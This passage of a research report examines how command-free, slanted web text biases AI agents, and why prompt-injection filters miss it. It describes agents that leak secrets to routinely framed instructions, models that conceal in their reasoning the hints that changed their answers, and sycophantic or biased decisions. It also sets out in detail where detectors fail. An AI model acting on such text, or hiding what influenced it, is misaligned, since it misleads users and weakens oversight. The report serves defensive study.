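The content of the self-reports may not have caused this result. A model can pick up traits from another model's output even when the text has nothing to do with those traits, particularly if both started from the same model. The paper acknowledges that this effect, called subliminal learning, may explain the result. If so, the result depended on which model wrote the self-reports rather than on their content. Researchers could check by having people rewrite the self-reports in their own words before training a model on them. That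 would also be more realistic, since a model's reputation spreads largely through what people write about it.

Grok came closer to a full loop outside the laboratory. Its posts of 8 July became a meme, Grok 4 apparently took the surname it gave from that meme, and the answer led to more news coverage. But the original posts had a different cause, and nobody has shown that the new coverage made Grok more likely to repeat that answer. xAI changed the prompts within days, which would have interrupted any such effect. There is also no evidence that anyone spread the meme to change Grok's answers, so it doesn't count as deliberate semantic manipulation.

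Whether the return journey matters depends on its strength. Let g be the share of a change in behaviour that comes back after one trip round the loop. If g is less than 1 and stays the same each time, the total change is:

total change = first change × (1 + g + g² + …) = first change / (1 − g)

Suppose the penny-pincher story first makes the assistant 4 percentage points more likely to recommend the cheapest product. If publicity about those recommendations adds another 2 points, g is 0.5 and the total increase settles at 8 points. If it adds only 0.4 points, g is 0.1 and the total is about 4.4 points, so the loop adds little. If g is 1 or more, the habit keeps growing until something stops it. The training experiments measure only the first change, not g.

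Researchers could measure g for the retrieval route without training a new model. They could put a false nickname into a closed collection of web pages and let a model search the collection to answer questions. They would then add its answers to the collection and repeat the process for several rounds. A second collection would contain the nickname but never receive the model's answers. If the model's behaviour drifted further with the first collection than with the second, the feedback would have caused the difference.

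## Why do input filters miss influence that contains no command?

Input filters miss this kind of influence mainly because developers train them to find other things, such as hidden instructions or openly harmful content. Better training could fix only part of the problem, because whether a slanted page misleads depends on what the user asked for, and most filters aren't given the request. Slanted text is also so common that a filter sensitive to it would mostly flag ordinary pages. Nearly all published tests of filters use hidden instructions, so we can only infer from them how filters handle praise or framing.

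### How a filter reaches a verdict

A typical filter is a small language model trained to separate attacks from harmless texts. Developers collect examples, label each one "attack" or "harmless", and adjust the model until it scores the attacks higher. Scores run from 0 to 1, and users of the filter often read them as the probability that a text is an attack. The company that deploys the filter picks a threshold, and its system blocks any text that scores at or above it and passes the rest to the main model.

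Suppose a filter scores three attacks at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and three harmless texts at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 catches two of the attacks and wrongly flags one harmless text. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false alarm but catches only one attack. No threshold sorts all six correctly, because one harmless text scores higher than two of the attacks.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of how well the scores separate the two groups. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. In the example, the attack scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.78. It would be 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for random scores.

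AUROC does not depend on the threshold a filter uses to block inputs, so a filter can have a high AUROC and still make poor blocking decisions. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) therefore assess ranking and blocking separately. The best detector in their tests varied by setting.

### What developers train filters to find

Some filters look for harmful content. *OneShield* (2025) describes two well-known examples: Meta's Llama Guard, which focuses on unsafe prompts, and Google's ShieldGemma, which covers harassment, hate speech and violence. Other filters, such as Meta's Prompt Guard, look for prompt injection. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of injection techniques, counts a text as an injection only if it overrides an instruction from the user or the application.

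The phrase "the industry-standard solution" does not override any instruction or contain hate or violence, so a filter that passes the accounting vendor's page has classified it correctly according to its labels, even if the phrase then changes the agent's recommendation.

Some content filters also largely don't target falsehood. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports a test of three generations of Llama Guard on prompts that ask a model to write misinformation. The first two typically flagged under 10% of the prompts. The third flagged 30% to 50% or more in most languages, though under 10% in Igbo. The test used requests rather than web pages, but the improvement suggests that developers can change what a filter responds to.

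A filter can also look for odd text. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes tests on text added to product listings to raise their rank in AI search. One filter removed text with high perplexity, to which a language model assigns low probability. It eliminated nearly all the meaningless strings but kept most of the text written like a product review.

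Two cruder filters, one matching phrases from a fixed list and the other checking for unusual length, did better against the review-style text and sharply reduced its success. Influence that contains no command can therefore have surface features that filters can detect. But the phrase list included common connecting words, so the phrase filter would probably flag many honest reviews too.

### Near-certain scores on missed attacks

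In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three detectors on attacks that differ from the ones a company had in mind when it set the threshold. The detectors were ProtectAI v2 and the 86-million-parameter and 22-million-parameter versions of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of a set of harmless stand-alone prompts, then kept it the same for all the other tests.

The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed. Jailbreaks are prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules. The last two rows cover instructions hidden in emails and tables. Some carried harmful content, such as a scam, while others used harmless wording and only changed the form of the model's answer, such as by having it translated.

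| Type of attack | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Direct injection | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Hidden instruction, harmful content | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Hidden instruction, harmless wording | 69% | 69% | 97% |

The detectors gave the missed attacks very low scores. Biswas measures this with "severity", the average of 1 minus the score over all the missed attacks:

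severity = average of (1 − score) over missed attacks

Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. This result follows partly from the thresholds, which were only 0.004 to 0.028. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.004, severity can't be lower than 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and also reports the missed attacks' average scores, which are better evidence than the severity figure. They were about 0.001 to 0.007, well below the thresholds in most cases.

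If a company plans to have a person review doubtful cases, the missed attacks would not reach the reviewer, because their scores are too low to mark them as doubtful.

Calibration error, a standard check on a detector's scores, can also hide the problem. It measures how far the scores are from the actual frequency of attacks, and 0 is best. On hidden instructions with harmful content, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had a calibration error of 0.06 over all texts but 0.91 over the attacks alone. The overall figure mostly reflects the harmless texts. If one text in 1,000 is an attack, a filter that gives every text a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated overall, even though it can't distinguish attacks from harmless texts.

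Biswas reset the threshold for the three detectors using harmless documents of the same kind as those containing the hidden instructions, again allowing 1% false alarms. The detectors still missed between 68% and 100% of the hidden instructions. A fourth detector was Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model that Biswas asked for a yes-or-no verdict. It missed about 80% of the harmless-worded instructions at its frozen threshold, but its AUROC on them was 0.91, so a better threshold could have helped.

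### Harmful wording or hidden instructions?

Biswas tested what the detectors respond to by separately varying whether an instruction's wording was harmful or harmless and whether the instruction stood alone or inside an ordinary document. The table shows the average scores.

| Detector | Harmless, alone | Harmless, in document | Harmful, alone | Harmful, in document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
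| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

A detector that recognised hidden instructions as such should give high scores in both "in document" columns, but none did. Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content rather than to the structure of an injection. The larger Prompt Guard 2's scores fit this well, since they rose with harmful wording and changed much less with placement.

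ProtectAI v2 fits this pattern less well. It gave its highest score to harmless wording on its own, and the surrounding document lowered the score for both kinds of instruction. To check whether the added length caused the drop, Biswas compared ordinary text with meaningless filler of the same length. The score stayed high with the filler, so the ordinary text itself seems to have lowered it.

The detectors' scores also poorly predicted how much an attack affected the main model. Biswas gave the hidden instructions to two Qwen models, which followed them 41% and 43% of the time. Attacks that a detector missed worked about as often as those it caught, within the uncertainty of the test.

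All these attacks contain a command. If a detector misses a command because its wording is harmless, it should have even less to detect in a page that contains only praise. This inference is reasonable, but Biswas did not test it.

### Newer detectors and their training data

Some newer detectors find hidden instructions much more reliably. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 detectors on three sets of attacks. BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and code answers, while AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate the data that agents receive from their tools. The table shows the share of attacks that five of the detectors caught with the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms.

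| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95% | 2% | 53% |
| Prismor | 4% | 72% | 15% |
| Sheltron | 57% | 20% | 95% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10% | 69% | 58% |
| Horizon-Labs | 38% | 82% | 100% |

A detector's rank on BIPIA did not predict its rank on AgentDojo. Training data explains at least some of the differences. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than as part of a tool's output. PIGuard caught 52% of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 56% of the outputs containing the nine that were not in its training data. Training on the words of an attack evidently didn't help when the text around them took an unfamiliar form.

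Horizon-Labs did best on the two agent tests. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, which have the same general form as the tests, although Liu found none of the tests' attacks in the training data the developers released.

If detectors transfer this poorly from one set of commands to another, there is little reason to expect them to recognise influence that contains no command. But the result for Horizon-Labs suggests that a filter trained on suitable examples could recognise slanted text. Its developers would have to decide which pages to label as manipulative, and often they couldn't tell from the page alone.

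### One page, two tasks

Suppose a manager choosing accounting software asks an agent what a vendor claims about its program. The vendor's phrase "the industry-standard solution" belongs in the answer. If the manager instead asks which program is best, the same phrase may bias the recommendation.

A filter that reads only the page gives it the same score whether the request is for a summary or a comparison, so it must make the same decision for both. If it blocks the page, the manager can't get the summary. If it passes the page, the praise enters the comparison. When the two requests are equally common, the filter is wrong about this page half the time, whatever its threshold.

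Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, ran a nearly direct test. They built 4,200 pairs of business emails addressed to someone with an AI email assistant. The emails in each pair differed in a single clause, which in one email claimed some authority for the assistant to act, such as a company policy. In the other email, the clause was neutral, such as a mention that an automated reply would be fine. Neither email contained the usual injection language, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions.

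Two versions of Prompt Guard scored the emails without seeing the user's request. Their AUROCs for telling the two kinds of email apart were 0.43 and 0.59, close to the 0.5 that random scores would give.

This shows that the detectors don't respond to claims of authority, which their developers hadn't trained them to find. A filter trained on these pairs might well detect the clause, but it still couldn't determine from the email whether the claim was true or whether the user had allowed the assistant to reply.

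The researchers then gave the emails to an agent based on Llama 3.3 70B. In one condition, the user asked only for a summary, so sending a reply was wrong. In the other, the user asked the agent to reply. The table shows how often the agent sent a reply in each condition.

| User's request | Neutral email | Email claiming authority |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| Review and reply | 97.3% | 97.7% |

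When the user wanted a summary, the claim of authority raised the rate by only 4.2 points, so the detectors' failure to detect it made little difference with this model. The user's request changed the rate by 44 to 48 points and determined whether a reply was appropriate at all, but it was never part of the detectors' input.

### Claims that a filter can't check

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also describe an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should process the refund if the approval is real, but not if the sender made it up.

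They argue that an agent without a way to verify such a claim faces an unavoidable trade-off. The argument applies equally to a filter. Suppose a true email and a false one are identical, and the filter passes this text with probability *p*. Then:

P(passes the false email) + P(blocks the true email) = p + (1 − p) = 1

Changing the threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the system needs more information, which it could get by asking the department head, for example. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that their proof doesn't show that such indistinguishable cases arise in every system, since that depends on what the system can verify.

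OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) says that filters placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch fully developed attacks, which increasingly resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people. Spotting these attacks becomes as hard as "detecting a lie or misinformation, and often without necessary context". OpenAI therefore also limits what a manipulated agent can do.

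OpenAI's example attack is an email containing explicit instructions and a false claim that the assistant has authorisation. It worked in 50% of tests with one particular user request. Slant can be even harder to detect, because a one-sided page may contain no lies.

### Does it help to show the filter the task?

One possible remedy is to give the filter the user's request along with the page. Liu tried this with two general language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, asking each whether a tool's output was meant to make the agent do something the user hadn't requested. At a 1% false alarm rate, they caught 54% to 78% of the attacks in the two agent tests, much better than most of the older detectors but worse than Horizon-Labs, which was given only the tool's output.

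The Qwen model did worst on the attacks closest to semantic manipulation. It caught 1% of the BIPIA instructions that change how a model answers the user's question instead of giving it a new task. This may be partly because Liu's prompt asked about actions. Asking about changes to the answer might have caught more, though perhaps with more false alarms.

Sheltron, a small detector, performed worse when it was also given the user's goal. It can accept the goal as a separate input, although its documentation doesn't describe this use. Its detection rate on AgentDojo fell from 20% to 9%, and at its default threshold, false alarms on harmless τ-bench outputs rose from 4% to 70%, probably because its developers hadn't trained it on inputs of this kind.

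Extra context can also disturb larger filters. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that five filters based on language models sometimes changed their verdicts when the researchers added retrieved documents, even a single harmless, irrelevant one. A filter needs to know the task to judge a slanted page correctly, but it also needs training in how to use that information.

### Why most of the flags would be wrong

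Manipulative pages are probably a small minority of what an agent reads, which makes even an accurate filter hard to use. If one page in 1,000 is manipulative, a hypothetical filter that catches 90% of manipulative pages and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones would divide 100,000 pages as follows.

| Type of page | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 100 | 90 |
| Ordinary | 99,900 | 4,995 |

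About 1.8% of the flags are correct, or 90/(90 + 4,995). A reviewer would find about 55 ordinary pages for every manipulative one. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 1,100 ordinary pages.

False alarms also accumulate over a task. If a filter has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each ordinary page, an agent that reads 20 of them has a 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, chance of at least one false alarm. Liu measured this by counting a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its harmless tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo, which blocked 69% of the tasks. PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a harmless message confirming a password change.

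Filters that look for commands can have much lower false-positive rates. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the harmless AgentDojo outputs and 0.7% of those in τ-bench. Ordinary tool outputs seldom contain orders addressed to an agent, so a well-trained detector can learn a clear difference between them and injected commands.

A filter looking for slant has no such clear difference to detect, because ordinary pages are full of slant too. Suppose 30% of the ordinary pages in the example praise something their authors sell, and a new filter detects praise perfectly. If all 100 manipulative pages also use praise, the filter catches every one, but it also flags 29,970 ordinary pages, so only about 0.3% of its flags are right. This is a worse record than the imperfect filter's, because praise appears in both groups. They differ in their authors' intent, which may leave no trace in the text.

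The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and nobody has a good estimate for command-free manipulation. For prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan that found more than 12,000 examples among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one in 100,000. At that rate, only about one in 5,600 of the invented filter's flags would be right. But the rate could be much higher among the pages an agent reads when it searches for software, because someone who wants to influence software recommendations will put pages where agents will find them.

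### A judge that knows what to look for

The strongest evidence in favour of filtering comes from Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*. They gave agents a dummy secret and asked them to summarise a web page containing an instruction to send the secret elsewhere. GPT-4o never leaked the secret when the instruction was openly worded. Across eight versions of one attack, seven of which presented the leak as a routine technical step, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of trials and GPT-4o-mini in 62.5%.

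The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini solely to judge whether a page contained an instruction to disclose a secret. The prompt listed several forms this might take. The model flagged all 80 cases across the eight versions and raised no false alarms on clean pages, even though it had often been misled by the same malicious pages when acting as an agent.

The judge had two advantages over the agent: it had no other task, and it had been told what to look for. The second advantage seems to matter a good deal, but a list of specific behaviours was not enough on its own. When Rahman and Kim gave the GPT-4o agent a policy that listed the same forms of disclosure and also banned sending the secret "in any form", leaks fell from 31.9% to zero in 120 trials. Without that catch-all, the agent leaked the secret in 48.8% of trials.

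Rahman and Kim call the judge's perfect score an upper bound because they wrote the judge's prompt for this type of attack. Also, each of the eight versions was a single fixed page, so the 80 cases are closer to eight independent tests than to 80.

The result shows that indirect wording doesn't make an attack undetectable, but it is less encouraging for detecting influence that contains no command. Rahman and Kim's judge could answer its question from the page alone, since ordinary pages don't contain requests for agents to transmit secrets. A judge could also tell from the page alone whether a vendor praises its own product, but almost every vendor does.

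A text can also be written to satisfy the model that judges it. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive language could raise a judge model's scores, and that telling the model to ignore such language helped only partly.

### Tests without a command

A filter can detect some slant if its developers build it to do so and it has other texts for comparison. *Epistemic Bias Injection* (2025), the later version of Wu and Saxena's paper, describes BiasDef, a defence that scores the slant of the passages retrieved for a question. The more slanted the planted passages are, the more reliably BiasDef separates them from genuine ones, but it also removes some relevant passages when nobody has planted anything. A lone phrase on a vendor's page is harder to detect because it may be no more slanted than the rest of the page or the competing pages.

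None of the detector tests described here measures ordinary praise, the case that matters most for shopping agents. Researchers could run Wang's tool listings through released filters, with and without the praise that made two OpenAI models pick a tool about 43 points more often. If the praise barely changed the scores, that would directly confirm that the filters miss this influence. If the scores rose, researchers would next need to score a large sample of honest product pages at the same threshold. A filter that also flagged most of those pages would be detecting advertising, which an agent comparing products can hardly avoid reading.

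## What reduces the influence when filtering does not?

The most promising remedy is to keep persuasive text out of what a model reads when it makes a choice, but this requires someone to control or rewrite that text. Telling the model to ignore the persuasion did little in most tests and sometimes made its answers worse. Limits on an agent's actions can prevent theft or overspending, but they don't correct a slanted summary.

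### Facts in fields instead of prose

In one part of the tool-listing study, Wang showed agents the same two tools in three formats. One tool's listing included praise and a numeric limit too small for the request, while the other tool could do the job. The first format was ordinary prose. The second put each tool's capabilities and limits in separate labelled fields, with the praise in its own field. The third left the praise out. The table shows how often each model picked the capable tool.

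| Format | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Prose with praise | 49% | 89% |
| Fields with praise | 75% | 87% |
| Fields without praise | 88% | 100% |

About two-thirds of nano's improvement came from the fields and the rest from removing the praise. For mini, only removing the praise helped.

Fields helped nano little when the listings contained no praise. With prose listings that had no praise, nano already picked the capable tool 84% of the time, so a directory might get most of the benefit by deleting the praise, without redesigning its listings. Fields also made nano less sensitive to the order of the tools, reducing the gap between the two positions from 71 points to 20.

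Some comparisons remained hard even with fields and no praise. When the agent had to convert units for the 300 MB file, nano picked the capable tool in only 70% of trials. Wang suggests stating limits in the units that tasks use, which takes a directory little effort.

Wang recommends that tool directories control the fields themselves, hide sales text from agents until they have chosen, and randomise the order of listings. Nobody has tested these changes together in a working directory. A provider could also enter a false limit, so the directory would have to verify the fields. Wang didn't test verification either.

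The method is harder to apply to the open web because nobody can make every vendor fill in a form. An agent could extract the price and features from a vendor's page, but the model doing the extraction would still read the vendor's praise for its product.

### Labels and warnings

Wang's earlier exploratory experiment tested three ways of disclosing a commercial interest: adding a "Sponsored" label to the sales-heavy listing, adding a three-star "commercial partner" rating to that listing, and putting a warning in the agent's standing instructions that some tools were commercial partners. The table shows the approximate share of trials in which each model picked the sales-heavy tool, across three kinds of consumer task.

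| Model | No disclosure | Label | Rating | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 95% | 85% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 99% | 65% | 57% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 74% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 85% | 58% | 72% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 34% | 48% | 51% |

The label lowered the share by 26 to 34 points in every model except DeepSeek-V3, but a lower share isn't always fairer. Both listings described the same tool, so an agent that ignored the wording would pick each about half the time. The label moved Claude from 13 points above an even split to 16 points below it, which is no closer to neutral. The warning left Claude almost exactly even but had no clear effect on the other four models.

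These results are less certain than those for fields. When Wang allowed for variation between tasks, several disclosure effects, including the label's effect on Claude, were no longer distinguishable from zero. A label also requires someone to know which listings are paid for, and it doesn't cover a vendor that praises its own program on its own website, because there is no sponsorship to disclose.

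### Telling a model to ignore what it has read

A developer could instead name the cue and tell the model to disregard it. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this with race and gender in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 to make 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each model made every decision once with the person's race and gender stated and once, in a fresh context, without them.

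The table shows the average size of the difference between answers with this information and answers without it. Differences are measured in the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes", so a difference of 1 multiplies or divides those odds by about 2.7.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
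| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the ones the model gave when it didn't have the information. The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, so a test of those averages alone would have made them seem more successful. The distances also exaggerate the practical change, because when a "yes" is almost certain, the model's output can move several units without changing the answer.

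It didn't help to add a version of each scenario with race and gender removed to the same conversation and ask the model to consider only that version. The distances were still 3.81 for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1. The original text remained in the context, where it could still affect the answer.

Instructions can also overcorrect. In a second test, the models judged disputes between the user and another person, such as roommates who disagreed about cleaning. GPT-4.1 normally favoured the user, but when told not to be sycophantic it favoured the other person.

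### Making the model consider the opposite wording

The three-stage method in *DeFrame* adds steps to the model's reasoning instead of adding a single instruction. Suppose a passage mentions an older and a younger job applicant, and the question asks which is forgetful. The passage gives no evidence either way, so the right answer is "unknown".

1. The model answers the question, works out whether the wording is positive or negative, and rewrites it the other way, for example by asking who has a good memory.
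2. It compares the two versions and writes a short guideline for answering both fairly and consistently.
3. It revises its first answer using the guideline.

The method takes four model calls per question instead of one. The researchers tested it on eight models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, using questions about social stereotypes from the BBQ benchmark. On average, it reduced bias by 93% and the difference in bias between positive and negative wordings by 92%. Simpler fairness prompts often reduced average bias without closing that gap.

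Much of the improvement may come from simply having the model revise its answer. On BBQ's disability questions, revision alone cut the gap between wordings for Llama 3.1 8B from 12.3 to 2.1 on the benchmark's scale, and the full method cut it to 0.2. On the race questions, the gap after revision was about 0.8 with or without the opposite wording.

The gain was also smaller on a test of open-ended answers to prompts about stereotypes. The full method reduced Llama's rate of harmful answers from 4.7% to 1.7%, but it reduced the difference between the two wordings only from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

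BBQ is a favourable test for this method because "unknown" was the right answer to every question the researchers used. A method that only made a model more cautious would reduce both bias and the gap between wordings. An agent that answers "unknown" would not help a manager who needs a recommendation for accounting software.

The method also addresses the wording of the question, whereas a vendor's praise is in a document. "An 80% chance of success" can be reworded as "a 20% chance of not succeeding" without changing the facts, so the method might well help with the medical and financial advice described earlier. Praise such as "the industry-standard solution" is harder to reverse, because "an obscure solution" makes a different claim. Nobody has tested the method on either kind of text.

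### Running the task again without the cue

Christian and Mazor got better results by giving each model the answer from a copy of itself that had not seen the race or gender. Both models usually adopted the copy's answer, which brought their decisions closer to the blind ones than any of the instructions did. In the disputes, Qwen followed the copy 85% of the time and GPT-4.1 79%. Some sycophancy remained, since GPT-4.1 followed the copy more often when the copy's answer favored the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%).

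In these tests, the researchers prepared the text for the copy. The models were less reliable when they had to prepare it themselves. Even when told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in only 24% of cases, and a third of its requests to the copy still contained pronouns that revealed the person's gender.

The same idea could protect the manager who is choosing accounting software. A program would rewrite the vendor's page in neutral language and run a paired test on the two versions. The number of runs needed for each version is approximately:

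n = (2.8 / d)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the recommendation under the two versions, and d is their difference. The 2.8 is the sum of two conventional values, 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the original page raises the probability from 50% to 60%, then n = (2.8/0.1)² × (0.25 + 0.24), or about 385 runs per version and 770 in all.

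| Change in the recommendation rate | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 1,561 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 |
| 50% to 70% | 91 |

Testing ten pages separately for a 10-point effect would take about 4,235 runs, which no company would do for one software purchase. The total includes 385 runs with the original pages and another 385 for each page, with only that page rewritten.

But the manager can avoid the effect without measuring it. That takes only one neutral rewrite of each page and one run of the agent on the rewritten pages, whose recommendation the manager then uses. The full test makes more sense for the agent's developer, who can apply the results to every later decision of the same kind.

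### An automated version of the test

Developers can reduce the harm from this influence by comparing cases that differ in one factor. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for hiring, loan and university admission decisions. One language model proposes factors that might affect the decision, such as an applicant's religion, and another rewrites each application to add or remove the factor. The system then counts the pairs in which the decision changes.

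If the factor has no effect, these changes should go in each direction about equally often. Suppose 1,000 loan applications produce 100 changed decisions, 70 in favour of the version with the factor and 30 against. The approval rates differ by only 4 percentage points, but the 70–30 split is four standard errors from an even one, since (70 − 30)/√100 = 4. In an unmatched comparison, with 1,000 different applications in each group and about half of them approved, the same difference would be only 1.8 standard errors from zero.

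Across seven models, the system found 52 effects that the models' reasoning seldom cited. Most were changes of 2 to 6 points. The system used 766 to 2,500 applications for each factor and cost $5,043 in total, or about $97 per effect. Stopping hopeless or already conclusive tests early saved roughly a third of the cost.

### Who decides what counts as neutral?

Changing even one factor in a text without altering others is difficult. Arcuschin and colleagues used a model to check whether each rewrite had changed anything else, and this check eliminated 42% of the proposed factors. Their subject was also easier than a sales page, because an applicant's religion plainly shouldn't affect a loan, whereas some of a vendor's claims should affect a purchase.

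Deleting the phrase "industry-standard" is reasonable when a vendor wrote it about its own program, but it removes evidence when an independent reviewer wrote it. A rewriter could describe "75% lean" beef as 75% lean and 25% fat, but that also changes what a reader might infer from the writer's choice of words. Arcuschin and colleagues leave the system's users to decide which factors are legitimate.

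Whoever decides which claims count as facts gains some influence over the recommendation. A shopping platform that earns commissions has a reason to classify its partners' claims as facts. If a language model rewrites the page, its own biases and the page's wording may both affect the result. A published rule would at least let outsiders check the rewrites, but a rule such as deleting every claim without a checkable fact would also remove some honest expert recommendations.

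Neutral wording doesn't correct one-sided evidence, either. If five accurate passages all argue for closing the main street to cars, the arguments against closing it are still missing after each passage is rewritten in neutral language.

### Do models mention the cue that moved them?

Checking a model's stated reasons takes much less work than running a task hundreds of times. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether this works, using 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. When a model switched to that answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

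The models were judged to have acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models didn't consistently acknowledge it more often. The table compares this judgment with a second method, which counted the hint as acknowledged if certain keywords appeared and sent the remaining cases to three other judge models.

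| Hint | Claude's judgment | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for expert opinion is the most relevant to semantic manipulation. The keyword method counted any reference to what the professor believes, while Claude judged whether the answer depended on it. A model can mention the professor's view and still present its answer as its own conclusion. A reader of the reasoning would often see the cue but not that it had changed the answer.

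Many users see only the final answer, which reveals much less. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they recognised. Another possible explanation is that the final answers were brief, since the prompt asked the models only to select one answer.

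The rates at which models acknowledge hints are hard to compare across tests. Young cites a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, perhaps because the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, or the model had changed between tests.

All these hints openly gave an answer, and a less explicit cue may leave less trace in the reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may act as a subtle bias that builds up over the reasoning, mostly without being mentioned, in which case no single sentence would reveal it.

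In one case that Arcuschin and colleagues found, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version of a loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. When religion changed the decision, the model cited it only 12.4% of the time. The researchers were looking for factors that models seldom cite, so this case doesn't show how often models fail to mention a factor that changed their decision.

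A model's failure to mention a cue is therefore weak evidence that the cue had no effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an expert's opinion changed an answer, and that the model acknowledges the influence 54% of the time when it occurred and never when it didn't. If the model doesn't mention the expert, the chance that the opinion changed the answer falls only to 0.46/(0.46 + 1), or about 32%. The figures may differ for praise. Wang planned a test of reasoning in the tool-listing study but didn't run it.

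### Limiting what the agent can do

To limit what a manipulated agent can do, OpenAI distinguishes sources from sinks. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending a message to a stranger. An attack needs both, so a developer who can't make every page safe can still put safeguards on the sinks.

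ChatGPT has a mechanism called Safe Url that is designed to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way to do the task. OpenAI's post gives no figures for how often this works.

The post addresses money only through an analogy. A customer service worker may be allowed to issue refunds, and some customers will lie to get one. A fixed cap on refunds limits the loss no matter how convincing the lie is. A company could similarly cap what its agent spends on software. This would prevent a disastrous purchase, but the agent could still make a poor one within the budget.

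None of this helps when a summary's only fault is its slant. When the agent recommends the accounting program with the boastful page, no private data leaves the company and no money moves. The recommendation goes to the manager who asked for it, and the harm comes later, when the manager acts on it.

Asking the manager to confirm a purchase helps only a little, because the manager would probably rely on the same recommendation when deciding. The request might be more useful if it also showed the rival program's price and features.

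### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, enforces limits of this kind more systematically. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan for the task as a restricted computer program. A second model extracts information from the untrusted documents but can't give instructions to the first. Ordinary software runs the plan and labels each piece of information with its source and who may read it. Before any tool runs, the software checks these labels against policies and allows or denies the action.

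With CaMeL, an order on a web page to send a file to a stranger can't change the agent's plan. If the page supplies a false recipient address, a policy can block a message to it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the prompt injections in the AgentDojo tests while completing a comparable share of the tasks.

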